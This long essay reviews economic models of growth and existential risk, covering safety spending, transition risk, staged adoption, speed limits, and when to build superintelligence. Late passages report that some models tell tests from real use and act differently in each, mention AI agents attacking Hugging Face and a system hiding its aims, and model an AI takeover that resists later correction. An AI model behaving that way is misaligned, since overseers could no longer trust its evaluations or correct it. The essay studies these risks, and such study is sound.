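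| Years from now | Normal speed | Twice the speed | Permanent halt today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 45 | 4.4% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| 65 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| 90 | 22.1% | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 22.1% | 11.8% | 39.3% |

Between years 25 and 65, the faster world has accumulated more risk than the normal one. People living then could easily conclude that acceleration had been a mistake, even though it eventually halves the cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

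A permanent halt to technological growth keeps the hazard at today's level forever, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. For example, suppose a shock returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if those standoffs were repeated enough times, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

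The cumulative risk could also be infinite if technology never becomes safe enough. Catastrophe would then be certain with or without a temporary acceleration in progress. A permanent acceleration might still help if it made the cumulative risk finite. So in this model faster progress never lowers the chance of long-run survival.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion on the EA Forum, objected that if risk is low today and would peak at a very high level, stagnation might be better than climbing the "risk mountain". Stagnation still becomes the riskier choice eventually, but that may take a very long time. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 700 years. At 0.001 percent, it takes about 70,000 years. The objection is therefore strong for someone who thinks present technology is nearly safe,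 or who cares mainly about the next few centuries. Risk could also fall during a halt in technology, since governments could still dismantle weapons and improve their relations.

### Why richer societies might become safer

The simplest model gives no reason to expect a safe future. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, hoping that more of it will reverse the trend may seem naive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add the idea that richer people are willing to pay more for safety.

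Economists already had a similar theory about pollution. A poor country tolerates dirty air for the sake of growth, then pays to clean it up once people are rich enough. Pollution therefore rises and then falls as income grows, a pattern known as an environmental Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an earlier version of Clancy's study, explains how Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in 2020. In that model, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, but a sufficiently rich society spends far more on safety technology. Reaching that point sooner means fewer dangerous years, which can make up for the greater danger in each.

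In the 2024 version, a planner decides how much consumption people give up for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for a system that detects pandemics. Here A also stands for the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share they actually consume:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend nothing on safety, the hazard doubles. If they instead spend all the gains on safety, their consumption stays at its old level, now half the maximum (x = 1/2), and the hazard becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half its old level. If they consume 71 percent of the new maximum, their consumption rises by 41 percent and the hazard does not change.

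The planner gives up consumption for safety until giving up any more would be a greater loss than the added safety is worth. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them and the future they stand to lose is less valuable, so the planner accepts every new technology with its full risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future becomes more valuable. The hazard rises until added safety is worth the lost consumption, and then it falls.

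How quickly it falls depends on the parameter γ (gamma), which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every fourfold rise in consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 1.5, each fourfold rise adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never pass a fixed ceiling.

In this model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. The value of the future then levels off while extra consumption matters less and less, so the planner keeps lowering the hazard. If γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite.

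When γ is 1, the hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, but the cumulative hazard still grows without limit. When γ is below 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard settles at a constant level. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, and with γ below 1 faster growth can make it happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. That evidence comes from present-day choices, so it is a weaker guide to how much a society many times richer would pay for safety.

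### What the simulation shows about speed

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year. The annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent in 2024 and peaks around 2049. As of 2024, the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years in 2024. The world skips a decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year. This lowers the cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, or 1.1 percent in relative terms. Permanently doubling the growth rate would have a much larger effect in this model. It would at least halve the remaining cumulative risk, from 0.43 to 0.215 or less, and raise the chance of survival to at least 81 percent.

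Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the hazard function's parameters to match a commonly cited figure for present risk and to make the graph easy to read. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but the date of the peak and the 65 percent figure are not evidence about the actual world.

The same parameters also imply very large sacrifices. After the peak, potential consumption keeps growing at 2 percent a year, while actual consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 percent. A century after the peak, people would give up at least 70 percent of what they could consume. Even with these sacrifices, the hazard would eventually fall by only about 0.4 percent a year, so about nine-tenths of the risk remaining in 2024 comes after the peak. Anyone who thinks voters might not accept such sacrifices has reason to doubt this version of the Kuznets curve.

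Safety may be much cheaper than that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. The spending is about 0.06 percent of world consumption and removes about 5 percent of the risk, which implies a β of about 87 instead of 2. Larger sums would probably achieve less per dollar, because the most effective projects come first, but if the same β held, giving up 0.8 percent of consumption would halve the hazard. The estimate suggests that a rich society could do a lot to reduce the risk before the sacrifices became painful.

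In the model, both growth and greater concern for the future lead the planner to spend more on safety. Once people are very rich, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard by 13 percent with the simulation's parameters, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by 43 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that the two effects can be similar in size, but with these values of α and β, growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3, which is higher than the estimates of 2 or less that they describe as standard.

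### Thorstad and the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity's risk of catastrophe is high now but will later fall, so surviving the next century or two could secure a very long future. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have all supported some form of it. If the risk stays high instead, preventing any one catastrophe is less valuable, because another is likely to follow. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, for example, humanity's expected future is only 100 years.

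Thorstad, who also criticised the case for an intelligence explosion, argues that people often assert this hypothesis without defending it well. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of one of his papers, he thinks the existential risk Kuznets curve is the best argument for it. But Aschenbrenner assumed in his 2020 model that consumption drives the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, since a society that consumed less could still know how to engineer a virus.

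Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model withstands this criticism. The hazard now rises directly with the level of technology, even if policy stays the same, which answers the objection as Thorstad first made it.

A version of it survives in the requirement that β be greater than α, which means that people can always lower the hazard by keeping their consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. If that is false, survival requires consumption to fall towards zero. The requirement is easy to believe about pollution, since money buys filters and cleaner fuels, but harder to believe about a weapon that any competent biologist could make at home, or about a superintelligence that people could no longer correct. Money could still pay for prevention before that point, so Thorstad's doubt becomes a question of whether people grow rich enough before they develop technologies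 that money cannot make safe.

The time scale also matters for AI. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a reader asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. The same question applies to the newer simulation, which runs for 400 years and peaks 25 years from now. If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in the late 2020s, there is little time for rising incomes to gradually increase safety spending.

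### When development itself is dangerous

The argument so far has covered only state risk. The 2024 version includes transition risk, such as the risk from the first atomic test or a draw from Bostrom's urn, by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta).

The time spent in a stage is inversely proportional to speed, so crossing the stage m times as fast multiplies its cumulative risk by m^(ζ − 1). Suppose a stage carries a cumulative risk of 0.1 at normal speed, which gives a 90 percent chance of survival. Crossing it twice as fast has these results:

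| ζ | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 × 2⁻¹ = 0.05 | 95% | The danger comes only from being at that level of technology |
| 1 | 0.1 × 2⁰ = 0.1 | 90% | Each experiment is equally dangerous however close together they come |
| 2 | 0.1 × 2¹ = 0.2 | 82% | Each experiment becomes more dangerous when people hurry |

The middle case is the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in *Life and Growth* (2016). Each advance in technology carries a chance of disaster, like pulling the trigger of a revolver with one loaded chamber. Making advances faster doesn't change the total risk from a given number of them. The risk falls only if there are fewer advances or each one is safer.

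Stagnation therefore has a much better case in Jones's model than in one with only state risk. If the present world is safe and all the danger comes from new technology, then stopping removes it. With γ above 1, the planner in this model eventually does stop, because people are rich enough that further gains are no longer worth the gamble. (Jones's 2024 model of AI and Bostrom's 2026 paper take up related choices about superintelligence.)

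Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs between technologies. It should be above 1 where people use the results of one experiment to make the next one safer, because moving faster leaves less time to study those results. The Castle Bravo planners misread the fallout from the earlier Mike test, and they might have corrected the mistake if they had had more time to examine it. AI developers who plan to learn from weak systems before building dangerous ones also need time between generations. Where a danger depends only on the number of attempts, ζ should be close to 1.

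### The safest speed

The real world presumably has both state risk and transition risk. The December 2025 abstract criticises earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. According to passages of that version reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, when both risks are present and hurrying makes experiments more dangerous, the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

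A simplified example shows where that speed lies. Suppose that getting through all the remaining dangerous technology at today's pace would carry a cumulative state risk of 0.1 and a transition risk of 0.025, and that ζ is 2. At m times today's pace, the total is:

0.1 ÷ m + 0.025 × m

The risk is 0.125 at today's pace, 0.1 at twice the pace and 0.125 again at four times the pace. Doubling the pace is safest, and the risk rises again beyond that.

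If the two figures are swapped, so that the transition risk is 0.1 and the state risk is 0.025, the total at today's pace is still 0.125, but the safest speed is half of today's. The best growth rate is positive in both cases, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner find, but reaching it means speeding up in the first case and slowing down in the second.

2PM concludes from the paper that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. That doesn't follow from the safest speed being above zero, because today's pace could already exceed it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the narrower claim that faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to the safest speed, but raises both beyond it. Telling which side of that speed the world is on would require estimates of both kinds of risk and of ζ, at least for the most important technologies.

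Good policy can make acceleration safer even if ζ is above 1. When faster progress raises the hazard, the planner has a stronger reason to spend on safety. In the 2024 model, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total transition risk if:

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

If β is 2 and γ is 1.5, ζ only has to be below 5. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed of a short stage lowers its cumulative risk from 0.1 to about 0.066 once policy adjusts. Without any change in policy, the risk would rise to 0.2.

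This favourable result depends on an assumption about safety spending that is often wrong. In the model, when two experiments take place at the same time, the same spending makes both safer. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way, because one system can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from doing experiments at the same time.

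The relaxed condition also applies only after safety spending has begun. Before then, acceleration lowers transition risk only if ζ is below 1. In their simulation, spending begins when the hazard peaks, around 2049, so the relaxed condition wouldn't apply yet. They note that this late start is unrealistic, because people already spend something on safety while the hazard is rising.

### When policy is poor

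The strongest results all assume a planner who weighs safety against consumption correctly for everyone. No such planner exists. The estimate that safety is cheap is also evidence that policy is bad, because a good planner would already have spent a few hundred billion dollars if that could remove a twentieth of the risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments' response falls far short of the best one, even if governments care little about distant generations. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, little more than a millionth of yearly consumption. That figure leaves out regulation and broader work against disasters, so the full cost is larger.

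The discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* reproduces a related objection that Shulman had made to Aschenbrenner's first draft. He argued that the main obstacles to safety are competition between states and poor understanding of the risks. If people solved those problems, they could have both low risk and high consumption. Otherwise, a country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich its people are, and greater wealth could fund the arms race as easily as safety.

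This objection applies to every version of the Kuznets argument, including the latest. The model's planner doesn't have to account for what another planner is doing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build AGI and choose between speed and safety. Below a certain market size, the companies gain on average from reaching AGI. Above it, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because letting a rival get there first would be worse. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

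Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but they say a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more cautious future sooner. Such a failure is easy to imagine given the history of international competition. Their claim is still useful for technologies that governments regulate reasonably well, where growth can increase the money available for safety without starting a race.

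They also reject the popular use of their argument to oppose AI regulation, because regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in the model. The EA Forum commenter who worried about the risk mountain suggested a practical approach that fits the model well: raising the share of resources spent on safety while leaving growth alone. Most people who work on existential risk seem to be doing that already.

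### Differential technological development

Even without a race, the basic result covers only a balanced acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of their own, in which dangerous technology speeds up and protection doesn't. Let the hazard at time t be:

(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first factor is technology, which grows faster when k is larger. The second represents policies and tools that improve over time regardless of what happens to technology. The cumulative risk is 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite otherwise. When k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2, which gives humanity a 14 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth, with k at 1.5, makes catastrophe certain.

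Protective measures often need calendar time. Treaties take years to negotiate, and clinical trials have to follow patients long enough to detect harm. If safe AI needs more calendar time to develop than unsafe AI, faster progress could bring unsafe AI first.

The risk from a single dangerous technology depends more on how long people go without a defence against it than on how fast technology as a whole advances. Suppose people invent a dangerous technology in year 10 and a complete defence in year 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year in between.

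| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 0.10 |
| Everything moves twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 0.05 |
| Everything moves half as fast | Year 20 | Year 40 | 0.20 |
| Only the danger moves twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 20 | 0.15 |
| Everything moves twice as fast, but the defence still takes ten years after the danger appears | Year 5 | Year 15 | 0.10 |
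| Only the danger comes five years later | Year 15 | Year 20 | 0.05 |
| Only the defence moves twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |

Doubling the speed of all technology is no better here than delaying the danger by five years, and much worse than speeding up the defence alone. If the defence takes ten years regardless of the pace of other technology, speeding up all technology has no benefit. It does harm if the dangerous technology keeps spreading or improving during those ten years, as in the example of CFCs and the treaty against them.

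Bostrom calls the better policy differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, which concerns movement along a given path and doesn't rule out choosing a better one. They agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

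In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh treats the risk of catastrophe as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Companies and states invest heavily in capability because it brings them profits or strategic advantage, but they invest too little in defence because much of the benefit goes to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Faster growth driven by private incentives is therefore likely to increase dangerous capability more than defensive capacity.

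For biology, Leigh lists measures of both kinds. Dangerous capability grows more slowly when companies that make DNA screen their orders and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens improve their security. Wastewater monitoring, rapid tests and vaccine methods that work against many viruses increase defensive capacity. These measures mostly leave the rest of the economy free to grow.

The policy is harder to apply where one discovery serves both purposes, which was von Neumann's worry. For AI, Leigh counts more autonomous models and faster AI-assisted research as dangerous capability, and methods for monitoring and understanding models as defence. But stronger models might also do much of the safety research, so delaying them could delay the defence. People who want to slow AI for this reason have to show that enough safety research can proceed without the stronger models, while those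 who want to speed it up have to show that the models would improve protection before they became too dangerous to use.

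## Models of adopting a technology before its harms are known

The growth models assume that people know how dangerous each level of technology is. Often they don't, and a common reason for distrusting rapid progress is that people use new technologies before they understand them. If a technology's harm takes five years to show, its use will have grown 32-fold by then if it doubles every year, but less than sixfold if it doubles every two years.

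Most of the harm is still hidden at that point. If the number of users doubles every year, 97 percent of them started within the past five years, so the harm to them has yet to appear. If it doubles every two years, the figure is 82 percent.

Speed looks dangerous here because the calculation assumes that harms take a fixed number of years to discover, however many people use the technology, and that they can't be undone. Either assumption could be false. If a drug has a side effect that affects one patient in a million soon after the first dose, doctors will probably discover it after a few million patients, whether those patients take the drug over one year or ten. Faster adoption then leads to earlier discovery without harming more people first. And if the damage disappears when people stop using a product, rapid growth makes the harm greater but still temporary.

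Wide use can also make a technology harder to stop. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints the passage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change is harder later because people and institutions have adjusted to the technology and those who gain from it resist controls.

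### Hidden danger after rapid growth

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) replaces the fixed lag with a random one. In its model, a catastrophe begins when some quantity, such as the stock of greenhouse gases, passes an unknown threshold. It strikes only after a delay, during which nobody can see that it has begun. Liski and Salanié call the chance that a catastrophe has already begun but not yet struck the "legacy of the past".

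Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the present scale of a technology is past such a threshold, and that the delay averages ten years. For a society that reached this scale 20 years ago without a catastrophe, the chance that one is on its way has fallen to about 3 percent. For a society that reached it last year, the chance is still 18 percent. Both societies use the technology equally and have had no accidents, but the one that grew quickly has much less reason to think it is safe.

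The best response to this hidden risk depends on whether cutting back would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the situation to skating on thin ice, where a skater who turns back after the first crack is nearer the shore when the ice breaks. If cutting back helps, the best policy after a rapid rise in use may be to cut use sharply and expand again once enough years have passed without disaster. If it hardly helps, a greater hidden risk favours more use, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

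### Waiting until the danger is clearer

Economists have known since the 1970s that waiting is valuable when a choice is irreversible and better information will arrive later. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, trace the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply it to technologies such as AI.

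In one model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have unknown harms. If it does, a "disaster" reveals them at a random date. From then on, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology if this year's gain is greater than:

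chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × discounted loss from being stuck

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back afterward. A sector using the technology therefore has a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, chance of getting stuck with it in the first year. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so adoption becomes worthwhile for more sectors, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest.

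The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies their formula to two versions of the new technology, assuming no disaster has happened.

| Years from now | Chance that the technology is harmful | Best share of sectors using it if it improves 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
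| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The more productive technology is worth trying earlier because it soon outperforms the old one, but it should then spread more slowly because the damage grows with its power. With a discount rate of 4 percent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year is as bad as about 71 years of damage at today's level (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026)). If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, it is as bad as 500 years. When growth is fast, delay also gives up a relatively small share of the benefits, since most of them lie far in the future.

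This result depends on the technology's growth rate being very close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5 percent and everything else stays the same, then under the formula the faster-growing technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower-growing one after about 36. The result also requires the damage to exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth always favours earlier adoption.

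Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption is more robust because it assumes only that harm is irreversible and that knowledge improves with time. They also show that companies will adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this, but a uniform tax corrects it only partly when companies face the least risk in the sectors most dangerous to society, because those sectors would still adopt first. They therefore suggest letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date.

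Carpenter and colleagues object that a regulator using this model needs some idea beforehand of how large the damage would be, and that the model does not include learning about its size. Acemoglu and Lensman partly answer that if the size is uncertain, any chance of very large damage favours a longer wait. But this reasoning could justify delaying almost any powerful technology, because someone can imagine it causing very large damage.

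### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can discover the harm only by using the technology.

In Gans's two-period model, a harmful technology causes more damage than benefit. The chance of noticing the damage in the first period equals the share of possible use that society allows, so it rises from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

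A numerical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and that there is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, the average net gains over both periods are:

| Policy | If people can stop using it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Use it fully at once | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Wait one period while tests find 80% of harms | 0.52 | 0.52 |
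| Wait one period while tests find 20% of harms | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the tests reveal so little that people should not use the technology in the second period either. Waiting therefore gains them nothing, whereas a full trial would be worth 0.50 if they could stop afterwards. With good tests, waiting is about as good as a reversible trial and far better than an irreversible one.

The advice therefore reverses depending on whether people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. If they can, holding back lets them learn while giving up little. Otherwise, holding back also delays the knowledge they are waiting for.

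Irreversible harm weakens Gans's case for speed but does not always defeat it. In the example, even a partial trial is not worthwhile if the chance of irreversible harm is 30 percent. At 28 percent, a trial covering about 43 percent of possible use is slightly better than never using the technology. Gans concludes that, when use is irreversible, learning should make optimists more cautious but can make moderate pessimists more willing to try the technology.

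Which assumption is right depends on the harm. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans thinks people can hardly assess misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers without putting AI on the market. These harms depend on how millions of people respond. Tests work better when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials more often do.

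Gans's model has a single decision-maker, but he points out that countries can learn from one another's mistakes. Each country then has a reason to let others go first, so the world may run too few trials.

A limited trial is a compromise between waiting and full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it on a restricted group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. A trial is attractive when small-scale use reveals most of what full use would, but less so for harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology.

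### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Discovering a danger may also take both wide use and time. If a drug causes cancer in one patient in a thousand after ten years, doctors could miss this if they followed only ten patients for ten years, or 10,000 patients for only one year. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, and that cannot reverse an expansion.

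The regulator in this model does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from society's because it may gain more than its share if the technology turns out well, or suffer less than its share if it turns out badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best for society in the worst case the regulator considers possible.

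The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it sets that level as the company's ceiling. Good news raises the ceiling and bad news can stop further growth, but the company may always expand more slowly.

In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator could achieve by deciding everything itself. The speed limit guarantees an outcome at least that good, because a company stays below the limit only if it has learned something bad or wants to keep its options open. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason it has to hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back.

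Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to change policy can act to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), instead recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a strict quota on experiments.

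Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, also find that limits on early actions can help, but for a different reason. In their model, decision-makers have biased beliefs about the danger, and a limit stops them from acting on those beliefs too freely.

The speed limit's guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the company, but the regulator still needs a reasonable estimate of the technology's danger, its benefits and how fast the regulator's own knowledge will improve. If it badly underestimates the danger, it will set the limit too high, and a company that has learned nothing more may expand up to that limit. The regulator also has to measure and enforce the limit, which is much harder when several countries are competing.

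Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Even without that attack, three years is a short record for a rapidly growing technology if some of its harms take five years to appear.

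### Catastrophes that end learning

These models work best for harms that people survive, because an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to respond. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster does great damage, but people can still use what they learn from it in sectors that haven't adopted the technology or can switch back. In Gans's model, people who find a reversible harm stop using the product.

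People can still learn something from surviving, but only by taking a large risk. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology already in use carries a 5 percent yearly risk of human extinction, and an 80 percent chance that it is safe. After ten years of survival, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 13 percent. At the start, the chance of extinction within those ten years was about 8 percent.

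Waiting to use a technology avoids the risk of using it, but people then can't learn how dangerous it is from the absence of a disaster. Waiting helps only if they survive the wait and spend it on research that would reveal the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs the hazard during a pause against the protection the pause brings later.

People could learn about a technology's dangers more safely from small accidents, but a fatal one may come first. A record without such warnings is more reassuring if a dangerous technology would probably have produced one by now. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and only a dangerous technology would produce a visible near miss. If a dangerous technology had a 90 percent chance of producing one by now, seeing none lowers the chance of danger to about 2 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance of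 producing one, seeing none lowers the chance of danger to just 17 percent.

For AI, the probability of a warning may depend on the system. The clumsy agents of July 2026 gave a warning, but a system that hid its aims might not.

Tests can replace some of this experience if systems behave the same way in tests as in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can distinguish tests from use and behave differently in each. Souly and colleagues warn that, as a result, a model's test results could stop predicting its later behaviour.

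More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) finds that models showed signs of suspecting a test 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations of ordinary use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is good evidence that laboratories can now learn more about models' everyday behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can learn how models would act if given a rare opportunity to take power, which may never arise in ordinary use.

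That leaves theory as a way to predict the harms. Physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to calculate what a superintelligence would do.

### Evidence that would show which model fits AI

For each serious harm from AI, researchers could record when people began using the system, when someone found the problem, and how much people had used the system by then. If harms tend to appear after a similar number of years regardless of use, the lag calculation applies and slower growth limits the damage. If they tend to appear after a similar amount of use, Gans's model fits better. Records of failed attempts to withdraw a system would show how much of the harm is irreversible.

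Another useful measure would be the share of serious faults that developers find before release. A high and rising share would support waiting for tests, provided that outsiders keep looking for faults the developers missed. The most useful evidence on loss of control would show whether the dangerous behaviour of strong models had already appeared in milder forms in weaker ones. If it usually had, developers could learn from weak systems and expand gradually under something like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. If it often appeared without warning, the absence of dangerous behaviour at one level of capability would be a poor reason to move to the next.

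The answer will probably differ between harms. Misinformation and job losses seem close to Gans's case, because they depend on how the public reacts and people can survive their mistakes. Neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's fits loss of control to a superintelligence well, because using the technology could be fatal and people would learn nothing just by waiting.

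## Models of when to build superintelligence and how fast to proceed

People can't learn from a technology's risks after it has killed everyone, so they have to decide beforehand how much risk its benefits could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models this decision. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. A planner chooses when to stop using AI, and people then keep the level of consumption they have reached.

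### How much risk extra growth could justify

In Jones's model, another year of AI makes sense as long as the benefit of 10 percent more consumption outweighs a 1 percent chance of losing everything. That holds until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts this ratio at six, based on how much people pay to avoid fatal risks today. It rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

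| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if humanity would become enormously rich by surviving. When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven.

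Growiec and Prettner add a danger that appears only after machines have taken control. An AI that shares human aims at first might later prove impossible to correct, for example when side effects of rapid growth come to light. Their probability of doom therefore has two parts:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

In this model, p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over decisions, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that it resists correction later. If all four are 50 percent, the probability of doom is 19 percent and that of a takeover that goes well is 6 percent. If they are instead 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent, the probability of doom falls to 15 percent, but that of a takeover that goes well rises to 65 percent. Two people who roughly agree on the probability of doom could therefore disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

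The takeover brings most of the economic benefit in this model, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold growth back. Growiec and Prettner put growth at 1.75 percent a year without a takeover, and think it could approach 20 to 30 percent with one. Their formula for wellbeing lets us calculate how large a one-off extinction risk this would justify. The next table assumes growth of 25 percent, a discount rate of 2 percent and present consumption at ten times the subsistence level. These values are illustrative, and others would change the figures.

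| γ | Highest extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. They conclude that, with such values, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might refuse to develop the technology if some risk remained. The planner would still pay heavily for safety if γ were 1 or below. The conclusion about paying for safety is therefore more useful, because it doesn't depend on agreeing on a value of γ.

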